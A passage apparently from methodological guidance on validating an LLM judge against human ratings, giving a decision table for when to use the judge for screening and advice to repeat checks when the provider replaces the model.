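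| The judge agrees with people on wide gaps but not on close ones | Use the judge for screening | Discard only settings that are far behind, and show people a few of those too |
| People prefer the human-driven recommendation by more than the margin, or the judge's errors have no pattern that a correction could use | Return to people | Use the judge only to rehearse the procedure |
| The confidence interval includes values on both sides of the margin | Return to people until more judgements are available | Do not count the result as a pass |

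A decision to use the judge applies only to the model version, prompt and task the researcher tested. If the provider replaces the model, she should repeat the checks and compare the new model's answers with the human labels she already has.
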